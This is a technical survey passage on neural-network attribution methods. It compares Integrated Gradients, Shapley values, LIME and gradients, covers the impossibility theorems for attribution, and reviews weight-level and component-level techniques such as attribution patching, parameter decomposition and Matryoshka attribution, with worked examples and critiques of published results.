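Agarwal and colleagues also proved that neither explanation can change abruptly between nearby inputs, and put the maximum rate of change at G/(2σ). That constant is slightly too small, since for f(x) = |x|, where G = 1, SmoothGrad's score changes at a rate of 0.8/σ at x = 0. Doubling the noise still halves the limit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that IG offers no such guarantee for ReLU networks. For example, with a baseline of zero and f = max(x₁, x₂), IG gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and all of it to x₂ at (0.99, 1).

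### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extended the comparison to eight methods and showed that each one fits a linear function g to the network f around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, which is how they alter the input, and in the loss, which determines whether g has to match the outputs of f or its gradients.

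| Method | How it alters the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Gradient | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by one random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the whole input by one number just below 1 | Gradients |
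| LIME | Covers random sets of features, with more weight on masks close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Covers random sets of features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Covers one feature at a time | Outputs |

The entry for IG assumes a baseline of zero, so multiplying the input by a number α between 0 and 1 gives a point on IG's straight line. At that point, the slope of the output with respect to the multiplier of feature i is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. This slope can vary along the line, but a linear function has the same slope everywhere. The constant that best matches the varying slope, in squared error, is its average, which is the IG score. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit the framework.

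Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least D. In the one-unit network, every straight line is off by at least 0.25 somewhere between x = 0 and x = 2. The gradient at x = 2 gives a flat line, which is exactly right for x ≥ 1 but off by 1 at x = 0.

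This follows almost immediately from the definition of D, because the other neighbourhood can be any set that contains the worst point. The theorem therefore rules out a linear explanation that is right everywhere, but a linear explanation could still be right at every point near the input.

To choose between methods, they propose a test called model recovery: if the network is itself linear, the explanation should return its weights. For f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return wᵢ, while the other five methods return wᵢxᵢ. This leads to different advice for different kinds of data:

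- For continuous features, use the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME. IG and gradient × input also qualify if the user leaves out the multiplication by the input.
- For features that are either 0 or 1, use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, because a small change to such a feature has no meaning.
- For features with several separate values, none of the eight is suitable, so the user should design a method with matching perturbations.

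Masks can completely miss a continuous feature's effect. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or replaced by 0, so every masking method gives the feature a score of 0, even though the function's slope there is −π.

As the example of the two investments showed, however, wᵢ and wᵢxᵢ both correctly describe a linear model. The advice about model recovery suits people who want to know how an output would respond to a change, but not people who want to divide the output among the features.

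Which explanation method does best can depend on the test. Han and colleagues used a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction changed. When they set the features to zero, IG, gradient × input and the masking methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

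### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Shapley values and IG both satisfy completeness, but Shapley values switch features on one at a time, while IG moves them all together. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both sets of scores must add up to 1.

Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature adds nothing, because the other is still 0, and the second adds 1, so each feature gets ½.

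For IG, both features equal α at each point on the line, so the gradients are α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂:

IG₁ = ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3

IG₂ = ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = 2/3

We can connect the two answers by dividing each feature's move from 0 to 1 into k equal steps and averaging the credit that x₁ earns over every possible order of the 2k steps. The average is (2k + 1)/(6k), which is 0.50 for one step, 0.42 for two, 0.35 for ten and 1/3 in the limit. With many small steps, a random order moves both features at nearly the same pace, so the path approaches IG's straight line. The limit is the Aumann–Shapley value, which *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) describes as the extension of the Shapley value to infinitely small players.

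For any product of powers with a baseline of zero, IG divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where IG assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁, and they find IG's division more equitable. IG's division is reasonable when intermediate values mean something, as they do for the brightness of a pixel. But if x₁ can only be 0 or 1, then x₁¹⁰⁰ = x₁, and the exponent doesn't change the output for any input that can occur. IG's extra credit for x₁ would then come entirely from inputs that cannot occur.

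Shapley values also come in several versions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that these give very different results, and that some assign credit to features the model does not use. Suppose f = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One version replaces missing features with their expected values given the visible ones. At (1, 1), knowing either feature then raises the expected output from ½ to 1, so x₁ and x₂ share the increase equally and get ¼ each, although the model ignores x₂. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. They recommend this version, which they call Baseline Shapley.

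### What the uniqueness proofs assume

The 2017 argument for IG's uniqueness relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a service among its users. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Neither condition holds for neural networks, whose outputs can fall as a feature grows.

Lundstrom and colleagues show with a counterexample that this gap matters. They use f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 0), and a path that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second as x₁ increases, and returns to 0 on the third as x₂ decreases. x₁ therefore scores 1 and x₂ scores −1. This method satisfies completeness and the other axioms in the original claim, but the claim allowed only paths on which no feature moves away from its final value, or averages over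 such paths. None of those paths could give a negative score here.

Their repair adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no feature gets a negative score. Together with completeness, linearity and a score of zero for ignored features, this leaves only averages over steady paths. (Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores.) But Shapley values are also such an average, so singling out IG takes further assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets:

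| Methods considered | Assumptions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow one steady path | Equal scores for interchangeable features with equal values; no effect from changing a feature's units |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; linearity; non-decreasing positivity; no effect from changing units; proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; linearity; zero for ignored features; symmetric monotonicity |
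| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | Credit in proportion to exponents for products of powers; scores that converge when polynomials approximate the function |

Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (1, 3), IG gives ¼ and ¾, as required. Shapley values give ½ each, because neither feature produces any output alone.

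Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its score per unit of change is not greater either. In the same example, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the scores per unit must be equal too. They are both ¼ for IG, but ½ and 1/6 for Shapley values.

These rules are reasonable for adding up dollars from two investors, but harder to justify for features such as an applicant's age and income, which have different units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

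### The impossibility theorem

None of these axioms requires a score to describe how the network behaves near the input, which is often what people want to know. A loan applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would help, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including IG and SHAP, cannot in general answer such questions.

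In their setting, a user sees the attributions and has to decide between two descriptions of what happens when one feature changes by up to δ, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Any decision rule has one probability of being right when the output rises and another when it falls. If the user ignores the attributions and flips a coin, these probabilities add up to 1. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method can achieve a higher sum in the worst case over all possible networks.

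The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest. It also assumes that the possible networks include functions that behave as described near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

A single feature is enough to show the construction. Let x = 1, with a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.1, and compare two networks:

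- Network U is f(x) = x.
- Network V rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at x = 1.

U and V both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both. Yet raising x slightly from 1 raises U and lowers V. Changing a function's output at the baseline can produce any other score without changing the function near x = 1. If V were 6 at the baseline instead of 0, its score would be −5. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because adding separate functions of the other features doesn't change this feature's score.

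A positive score therefore does not guarantee that increasing a feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but this is inaccurate. IG satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem concerns what those properties fail to guarantee for input features. (*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses a different task, attributing a language model's outputs to its internal representations and weights.)

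Training might rarely produce networks like V, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered an average case, with functions such as f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is a random number from a standard Gaussian distribution. They conclude that the sign of a complete score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time, but their proof leaves out the average of the baselines, so it works only if that average is zero. With baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, equally likely, the signs disagree 31% of the time. With a single baseline of 0.8, which meets their stated conditions, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

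Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and IG performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did so on images. The image results are less informative because each feature was a single pixel, and people usually ask about whole regions.

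### Methods outside the theorem's premises

The gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes the two example networks because it is 1 for U and −1 for V. SmoothGrad and C-LIME also distinguish them if the noise is small compared with δ.

Occlusion is not complete either, but it still gives both networks a score of 1, because it compares the same two outputs as IG. LIME with masks has the same weakness, as does any other method that only keeps features or replaces them with the baseline. The version of LIME that performed well on tabular data used Gaussian noise instead of masks. IG without the multiplication by the input, which Han and colleagues recommend for continuous data, gives the average slope from 0 to 1, which is also 1 for both networks. To answer local questions, a method therefore has to examine the network near the input, and dropping completeness does not ensure that it does.

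Local methods are also limited, because the slope at one point does not show how far from that point it holds. The function 0.01 sin 200x has a slope of 2 at x = 0, but it starts to fall once x passes about 0.008. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this concern into a general result. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, as measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

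Gradients and SHAP both become informative under stronger assumptions. Gradients are informative if the slope and curvature are known to be small, since a limit on curvature also limits how quickly the slope can change. SHAP is informative if the tree is known to be shallow. A developer could also supply an explanation that holds throughout a region rather than at one point. Günther and colleagues argue that without such additions, current methods are unsuitable for the explanations that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act requires. Their results are strongest for an outside auditor who knows nothing else about the model, since a developer who has tested it widely knows more than the theorem assumes.

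Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features). Two equally accurate networks may each rely on a different one of two such features, as probably happened with the networks trained on the Granada bus survey. Rankings faithful to each network would then differ, so they would not be stable. Tying the two features avoids this conflict but leaves the ranking incomplete.

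*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can succeed.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it on the network itself. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ, the user tries n random values in that range and looks for a change in the output. This never raises a false alarm if the feature has no effect. If the feature can change the output by at least ε, the probability of detecting it is

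1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The limit L matters because an output that cannot jump must differ from its original value over a whole stretch of inputs, which random values are likely to hit. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each attempt has a 40% chance of success, so five forward passes detect the effect 92% of the time.

The number of passes grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 passes, comparable to computing a few RISE maps, give a detection rate above 90% for a watermark of ten pixels. At the same rate, 20 pixels would take about 200 million passes. The guarantee also requires a value for L, which is hard to establish for a deep network and can be very large.

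Narrower questions take far less computation. To find out whether erasing a watermark changes the model's diagnosis of one X-ray, a doctor needs two forward passes, one with the watermark and one without. This works only if the edited X-ray still looks like a real one.

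## Finding the weights responsible, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can test part of a network by removing it, as easily as they can erase part of an X-ray, but deciding which part to remove is difficult. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so setting each one to zero separately would take about 25 million forward passes for a single photograph. Researchers first used gradients to pick out the weights or internal units most likely to matter, then removed some of them as a check. More recent methods define importance by the effect of removal and use gradients only to search for the important parts.

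### Saliency maps for weights

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, computed saliency for weights instead of pixels, to find the parts of an image classifier behind its mistakes. For an image x with correct label y, the saliency of weight wᵢ is

sᵢ = |∂L(x, y)/∂wᵢ|

where L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The images have to be new to the network, because training pushes these gradients close to zero on the training images.

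Nobody can read a list of 25 million scores, so Levin and colleagues averaged them within each convolutional filter, a small group of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. A filter often specialises in one kind of edge, texture or shape, and ResNet-50 has roughly 25,000 filters. The averages are still not comparable, since filters near the input have large gradients for almost every image. The last step therefore compares each filter's average s̄ₖ with its usual value:

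zₖ = (s̄ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the filter's mean and standard deviation over the validation images. Suppose an early filter averages 0.50 on one photograph, and its usual value is 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its score is 0.4. A deep filter that averages only 0.02 scores 5 if its usual value is 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.003.

To check the scores, they set the most salient filters to zero for each ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified. Zeroing the top 100 filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Confidence in the correct class rose most after zeroing about 20 filters, and zeroing about 30 corrected 12% of the errors. Zeroing more than that undid some of the benefit.

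The fall in wrong-class confidence is the weakest part of this evidence. Removing salient filters also lowered the network's confidence on images it had classified correctly, which suggests that the score partly reflects how sensitive any output is to a filter. The corrected errors are more persuasive, because there is no particular reason to expect indiscriminate damage to produce the right answer, but 88% of the errors remained.

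Saliency was also not designed to predict the effect of removing a weight. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about −w × ∂L/∂w, but saliency leaves out the size of the weight and the signs of both the weight and the gradient. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 1 has ten times the saliency of a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.1, yet removing the first lowers the loss by about 0.01 and removing the second lowers it by about 0.2. Skeletonization's score from 1988 included both the weight and the gradient.

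A small adjustment is closer to what a gradient measures. Levin and colleagues took one training step on one misclassified image at a time, changing only the 150 filters most salient for that image, 0.6% of the total. This corrected as many of the images as changing the whole network did. It also corrected other images with similar saliency profiles, which the network had never trained on, more often than adjusting random filters did. Images with similar profiles usually involve the same confusion, such as mistaking a Great Pyrenees for a kuvasz (another large white dog) or the reverse. The adjustments also introduced new errors, so they provide evidence about which filters matter but not a way to repair a network.

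A further gradient can also show which pixels in the image most affect the scores of the chosen filters. For a great white shark that ResNet-50 had labelled "killer whale", these pixels lay mainly on a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone did not correct the label, but covering all the highlighted areas did. When Levin and colleagues pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. This pasting test is better evidence than the map because it tests the suspected cause on new images.

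### Replacing internal units

Researchers who study language models usually examine parts larger than single weights, such as neurons and the attention heads that move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Setting a part's output to zero may put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Activation patching avoids this by replacing the output with the one the same part produces on a second prompt.

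For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An experimenter runs a second prompt with the names swapped, copies one head's output from that run into the first, and measures how much the preference for "Mary" changes:

Δ = F(with n replaced by n′) − F

Here F is the preference, n is the head's own output and n′ is its output on the second prompt. Every part needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron outputs to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

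Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces all these runs with one derivative:

Δ ≈ (n′ − n) × ∂F/∂n

The method covers all parts of the network in three passes. Its formula is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline, so it has the same problem with saturation as gradient × input.

Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in attention. A softmax sets how much a head attends to each token by turning scores into shares that add up to 1. With two tokens, the share of one depends on the difference between their scores. If the difference is 6, the share is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If the second prompt changes the difference to −2, the share falls by 0.88, but the fall estimated from the slope is 0.02. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute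 than two extra forward passes for all the heads together.

Attribution patching can also miss a part whose effects nearly cancel. For example, a neuron might raise the output by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about 0.001, and the neuron looks irrelevant. To expose such cases, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, which takes one more backward pass for each layer.

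They recommend using the estimates to rank the parts, then patching the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This removes false alarms from the top of the list but doesn't find important parts that the gradient ranked near the bottom. To check for those, they patch random groups of the remaining parts, which gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

### How far off the shortcut is

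*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patching for the connections between parts of a model. The agreement was weak, with one set of scores accounting for 27% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which the paper infers that attribution patching's estimates are roughly twice the true effects. This inference is doubtful, because the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two sets' standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27 = 0.52, so the standard deviations must be almost equal, and the shallow slope reflects scattered errors rather than a general exaggeration.

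Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the errors. They found that most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responds to the replacement, not from the nonlinearity of the part itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the individual part, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the curvature term:

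Δ ≈ g·δ + ½ × δᵀHδ

where δ = n′ − n, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Optimal brain damage used a term of this kind for single weights. For large replacements, they split δ into several shorter steps and correct each one.

The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one with Mary and John, and in the fact task the model has to complete a factual statement.

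| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five short corrections | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The errors can affect which heads a researcher studies. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

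However, curvature explains only part of the measured error in the table. IG along the path of a single head should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. The unexplained error may come from a mismatch between what the estimate and the reference measurement replace.

The correction also takes more computation than patching a head directly, which is exact and needs one forward pass. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction and ten for five short ones. IG can move all the heads together along one path, as it normally does with pixels, and then needs only as many passes as there are steps. Zhang and Wang describe IG as infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task, but their estimate is for a version that follows a separate path for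 each head.

A few months later, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used real patching to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors for many parts have the same sign. The method measures a small sample of parts exactly, takes the median error and adds it to every estimate it has not checked. For example, if the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, it adds 0.03, so the one large error has no influence. It uses the rest of its measurements on the parts with the largest estimates.

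With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error on three tasks by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. A part's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same kind. When Zhang and colleagues learned each part's typical error from a few prompts, the error in its average effect on factual completion fell by 75% to 79%. Learning these errors requires real measurements in advance, so it is worthwhile only for large analyses, in some cases those of a few thousand prompts or more.

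### From weights to components

Single weights, filters and heads are convenient units because the network's design already defines them. But one mechanism might use weights in several layers, and one weight might serve several mechanisms. Parameter decomposition therefore tries to learn the units. It writes the full list of weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component can contain part of any weight in the network. If the network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold that fact, even if the weights that store it are spread across the network. Removing that component should not change the network's output on inputs about something else.

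Any network has countless such sums, so the method needs rules for choosing one. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced in January 2025, minimises three losses:

- Faithfulness: the components should add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the few components that matter most for an input should reproduce the network's output without the others.
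- Simplicity: each component should use as few layers as possible, and as few independent directions within each layer.

The method scores each component's importance by multiplying the output's gradient with respect to each weight by the component's share of that weight, then adding up the products. It runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. The scoring uses the same gradient shortcut as skeletonization and attribution patching, but applies it during training.

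Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over two or more layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors in all three. Unlike tests on photographs, these tests provide a correct answer to compare the results with, but the models were tiny.

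The method would need a lot of computation and memory for a language model. It takes one backward pass per output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. Each component is also as large as the network, so 10,000 components of a model with 67 million weights would contain 670 billion numbers. The user also has to choose k, and small changes in k could make the method fail on the toy models.

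### Importance as the freedom to remove

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey dropped both k and the gradient attributions in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, citing evidence that such attributions approximate real effects poorly and sometimes fail the randomisation test. Their components are also much smaller. Each belongs to one weight matrix and is the product of one column and one row of numbers. A 768 by 3,072 weight matrix has 2.4 million entries, but each of its components takes only 3,840 numbers to specify.

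They define a component's importance by how far one can remove it without changing the output. For every input, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component. Training then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays whole, and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The loss penalises any change in the output, both when all layers have random masks and when only one does. Another penalty, the sum of gᵖ over the components for a chosen power p, pushes the importances towards zero. Together with faithfulness, this makes four losses.

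The definition distinguishes two cases that IG scores identically. Suppose two components with multipliers a and b produce the output min(1, a + b), so either one is enough. The output stays at 1 under every permitted removal only if the two importances sum to at least 1. The penalty then gives each component an importance of ½ if p is above 1, or gives one component 1 and the other 0 if p is below 1. If the output is max(0, a + b − 1), both components are needed and both importances must be 1.

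The method recovered the mechanisms in all of the 2025 toy models and in two harder ones that the attribution-based method could not handle in practice. But each component lies in a single matrix, so someone has to group those that work together, and Bushnaq and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a language model.

### Choosing the worst removals

Random removal can miss the effects of components that cancel each other out. Suppose ten components each push an output up by 1 and ten push it down by 1. Removing all twenty changes nothing, and shrinking each by a random amount typically changes the output by about 1.3. Removing only the ten that push it down changes it by 10, but random sampling will almost never select exactly those ten.

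*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a search for the most harmful removals. At each training step, gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers within their permitted ranges to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then adjusts the components to reduce that error. The adversarial method has five losses. The first two penalise changes in the output, one under random removals and the other under the worst removals found. The third keeps the importances low. The fourth discourages components that matter for too many inputs, because two unrelated mechanisms can otherwise share a component. The fifth keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights.

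In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 possible components, of which it used 9,972. On average, 205 of the components used, or about 2%, were important for any one token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when the components replace its weights. The last column gives how far the original model was through its training when it reached the same loss.

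| What remains | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important components reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using only 2% of the components per token compresses the model notably and raises its prediction loss by only 0.23. But the share of training in the last column shows that this small rise represents much of what the model learned late in training. The components that the method marks as unimportant therefore contain some of the model's knowledge.

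The decomposition also withstands only a fairly short search for harmful combinations of unimportant components to remove. After 20 steps of searching, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83, which rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Under the usual definition, giving every token in this model's vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable anyway.

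In the model's second layer, a pair of components operating across several heads made tokens attend to the ones just before them. Removing one of the two sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Attribution patching applied to one head at a time would have revealed only parts of this mechanism.

### The comparison with transcoders

The main alternative for finding such units is the transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate a layer using many units, only a few of which are active at once. It describes what the layer does without using the layer's own weights.

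Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the neurons in all four layers of the model with either their components or transcoders, and measured how much worse the predictions became. For the same number of active parts, the components worsened predictions less, under all three ways of counting the parts. This comparison favours the components, because they were trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate one layer at a time. When all the methods were trained and tested on the same range of objectives, the components no longer had a clear lead. Their remaining advantage was that they also did well on objectives not used in training, which the transcoders tended not to do.

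The evidence on splitting is stronger. Transcoders given more units tend to divide a general unit into narrower ones, so the number of units depends on the user's choice. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder units in use rose almost in proportion to the number available. The stable component count is expected under the removal rule, because extra copies of a mechanism would distort the output whenever they were only partly removed.

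They also tested how easy the components are to understand by giving a language model several texts that activated a component and one that did not, and asking it to find the odd one out. The components scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, provided the test ignored importances below 0.1.

None of these decomposition methods is gradient-free. Gradient descent trains the components, and the 2026 method also uses gradient ascent to find the worst removals. Bushnaq and colleagues also use gradient attributions in their attribution graphs, which trace how one component influences another. However, the training losses now measure the effects of actual removals, so a misleading gradient can slow the search but cannot by itself make a component count as unimportant.

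### Learning a ranking of parts

*Matryoshka attribution*, from September 2026, applies a similar idea to units that the network's design already defines. Instead of creating components, it learns a single ranking of heads, neurons or connections for a task. Every part i starts with a score sᵢ of 0. Each training step then does the following:

1. Choose a random budget k between 1 and one less than the number of parts.
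2. Give each part a mask mᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and c is the number that makes the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model with each part set to mᵢ times its own value plus (1 − mᵢ) times its value on a second prompt.
4. Use the gradient to raise the scores of parts that help preserve the original answer.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every part's mask grows with the budget, so smaller selections are contained in larger ones. One training run therefore covers all sizes, whereas earlier mask methods need a separate run for each.

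The gradient in the last step shows how the method relates to older ones:

∂ℓ/∂sᵢ = mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) × (Gᵢ − Ḡ)

Here ℓ is the loss and Gᵢ is gradient × input for part i, measured in the masked model with the second prompt as the baseline. Ḡ is a weighted average of G over all parts. So the first update is gradient × input minus its weighted average.

At the start all scores are equal, so every mask has the same value t = k/N, where k is the budget and N is the number of parts. The model is then a fraction t of the way along a straight path from the second prompt's values to its own. Averaging the first update over all budgets therefore averages Gᵢ along this path. The result is IG with the average subtracted and each point weighted by 6t(1 − t), which is 1.5 in the middle and 0.54 a tenth of the way along. A different choice of budgets gives every point equal weight.

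The result about IG assumes ordinary gradient descent, but the main experiments used Adam, which rescales each update. With Adam's usual settings, the first update depends almost entirely on the sign of (Gᵢ − Ḡ). In later steps the method differs more from IG, because it measures each part while others are already partly replaced. Its final scores are also not complete, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply.

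### Cost and benchmark results

Learning a ranking of a model's parts takes far fewer passes than removing the parts one by one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,057 parts, made up of 1,024 attention heads, 32 blocks of neurons and the input. The figures below are for ranking parts at this level of detail, and the figure for single replacements assumes 100 prompts.

| Method | Prompts | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one part at a time | 100 | 105,700 forward |
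| Gradient × input | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 backward |
| IG, 30 steps | 100 to 1,000 | 3,000 to 30,000 backward |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 500 backward |

Matryoshka Attribution took 5,000 backward passes to rank connections instead of parts. The counts exclude the forward passes that accompany each backward pass. They also exclude the extra training runs needed to choose a learning rate, a setting that gradient × input and IG do not have. The method produces one ranking for a whole task, so it cannot explain an unusual answer to a single prompt.

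The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests such rankings on four language models with between 0.1 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks include completing the sentence about Mary and John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The test keeps the k highest-ranked parts, replaces the rest with their values on a second prompt, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer:

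Faithfulness(k) = [ d(k) − d(0) ] / [ d(all) − d(0) ]

where d(k) is the score of the right answer minus the score of the second prompt's answer. Faithfulness is 0 when nothing remains and 1 when everything does. The benchmark score is the area under this curve as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%.

On the benchmark's secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution's ranking of connections scored 5.6 on average, against 1.95 for the next-best method. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

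A selection that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 does not mean that the selected parts reproduce the model unusually well. Suppose some parts raise the preference for the right answer by 3, others lower it by 2, and the second prompt's values contribute nothing. The full model's preference is then 1, but keeping only the helpful parts gives 3. Matryoshka Attribution is trained to increase this preference, so it learns to leave out parts that lower it, even though they are part of how the model works.

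The score also depends little on small selections, because 90 percent of the area comes from selections that keep at least a tenth of the parts. A random ranking scores about 0.25 simply because faithfulness reaches 1 when every part is included.

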